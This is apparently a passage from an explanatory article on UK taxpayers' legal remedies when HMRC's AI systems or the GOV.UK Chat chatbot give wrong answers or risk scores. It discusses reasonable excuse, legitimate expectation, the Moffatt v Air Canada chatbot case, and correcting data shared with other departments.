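HMRC has a duty to be candid with the court about how it made the decision. This duty helps once a case is under way, but the taxpayer must start the case within three months and may not learn of the AI model until much later. A letter threatening judicial review is a cheaper first step, as Tax Adviser points out about Yaxley's case, because it gives HMRC a chance to change its decision before anyone pays court costs.

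Very few taxpayers go as far as judicial review. They made 31 applications against HMRC in the first half of 2025, according to RPC's *A Review of Contentious Tax in 2025*. Mondaq's *Tax Disputes Newsletter January 2026* reports that their success rate had halved over five years.

### If the chatbot was wrong

Taxpayers may also get into trouble by following a government chatbot's advice. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a charity initiative, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. But the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a great deal. The Government Digital Service had found the chatbot 90% accurate across all topics, but LITRG's smaller test suggested it was less accurate on tax.

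Suppose a man relies on that answer and doesn't report the gain. He can avoid a penalty for not reporting it if he has a reasonable excuse, which depends on whether he acted reasonably for someone with his experience and in his position. If he instead files an inaccurate return, HMRC can penalise him only if it proves he was careless or worse.

He has a fair argument on either point, because he asked an official service a simple question and got a definite answer. In the 2018 *Beardwood* case, according to *Taxation*, a tribunal held that a taxpayer should have been able to rely on HMRC's published guidance. But the *GOV.UK app terms and conditions* warn that the information may not be accurate and tell users to get professional advice before acting on it. A tribunal might excuse a first-time giver and expect more of a landlord with an accountant. He would also need evidence of what the chatbot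 told him. LITRG recommends taking screenshots, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) says that users who clear their chats lose access to earlier answers. No UK tribunal appears to have ruled on a case like his.

A reasonable excuse removes the penalty but not the tax. To avoid the tax as well, he would normally have to seek judicial review and show a legitimate expectation, meaning it would be so unfair for HMRC to go back on what it told him that a court should stop it. According to Monckton Chambers' *The Quick Guide to Legitimate Expectation in Tax Cases* (2018), HMRC's statement must be clear, unambiguous and free of any relevant qualification, and a taxpayer who asks for a ruling must put "all his cards face up on the table".

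GOV.UK Chat would probably fail this test. Its terms qualify every answer, and the Government Digital Service, not HMRC, runs it and calls it "an experimental AI tool" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). An answer from Ask HMRC Online would at least come from HMRC, but a short exchange rarely includes all the relevant facts. Even a formal ruling can fail for that reason. According to Tax Insider's *Will HMRC stick to its word?*, the company Airline Placement lost a favourable VAT ruling because its application had been misleading.

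Companies have had mixed results when trying to hold HMRC to its ordinary published guidance. Vacation Rentals succeeded in the Upper Tribunal, as Out-Law's *'Sophisticated taxpayer' could rely on HMRC published guidance* reports. Aozora, a finance company that had not specifically relied on HMRC's manual, failed to get a relief that HMRC had wrongly promised in it, according to Macfarlanes' *Relying on HMRC's guidance*.

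In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Nathwani cites, a Canadian passenger did better. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt damages for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

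HMRC could hardly blame its chatbot either, but the rest of the reasoning is hard to apply to HMRC. An airline can choose to give a discount, whereas HMRC must collect the tax that Parliament imposed. Damages also compensate for a loss, and bad advice does not cause a loss if the person owed the tax anyway. The man who gave away the house would have to prove that he would have kept it if the chatbot had answered correctly, and then overcome terms that exclude liability.

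Nathwani suggests that a chatbot's reply to a taxpayer's own question should carry more weight than a general guidance page, which leaves readers to work out how the rules apply to them. This argument is good if the taxpayer has given the relevant facts, but it is weaker for another of LITRG's questions. Someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. The chatbot's answer was no, but the correct answer depended on their total income, which they had not mentioned.

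Tax Adviser reported in 2025 that HMRC was also developing a language model to help its officers answer taxpayers' questions. If an officer passes on a wrong answer from the model, it is HMRC's own statement, and the taxpayer can rely on it as much as on any other advice from an officer, whether or not they know about the AI. A taxpayer who has read the guidance and is still uncertain can apply in writing for a firmer answer through the service described in HMRC's *Find out about the Non-Statutory Clearance Service* (2026).

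### When HMRC has passed the mistake on

A taxpayer can win against HMRC and still suffer from the original mistake, because HMRC shares information with other departments. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, uses earnings data from HMRC to calculate Universal Credit. Suppose HMRC's software matches a claimant to someone else's job, and the department cuts her benefit. HMRC can correct her tax record, and a tax tribunal can correct her tax bill, but neither can restore the benefit. She has to ask the department separately to reconsider, usually within a month. If she waits for the result of a 45-day review at HMRC, she may miss that deadline, though the department can accept late requests.

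Data protection law deals with part of the problem. Under Article 19 of the UK GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks. But Article 19 doesn't require recipients to reconsider decisions they made using the old data. It is also hard to apply to risk scores, because HMRC could argue that a high score accurately recorded its model's estimate, even if the taxpayer had done nothing wrong.

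Nathwani wants a way for HMRC to correct results it has sent to other departments, and for those departments to correct their decisions, particularly when an audit finds an error that affects many people. He thinks this needs a government-wide policy, since an HMRC charter could not bind the departments that receive its data. HMRC would at least have to record where it sent each result. Otherwise, it could discover that a model had produced wrong results for 10,000 people and be unable to tell the other departments which decisions to reopen.
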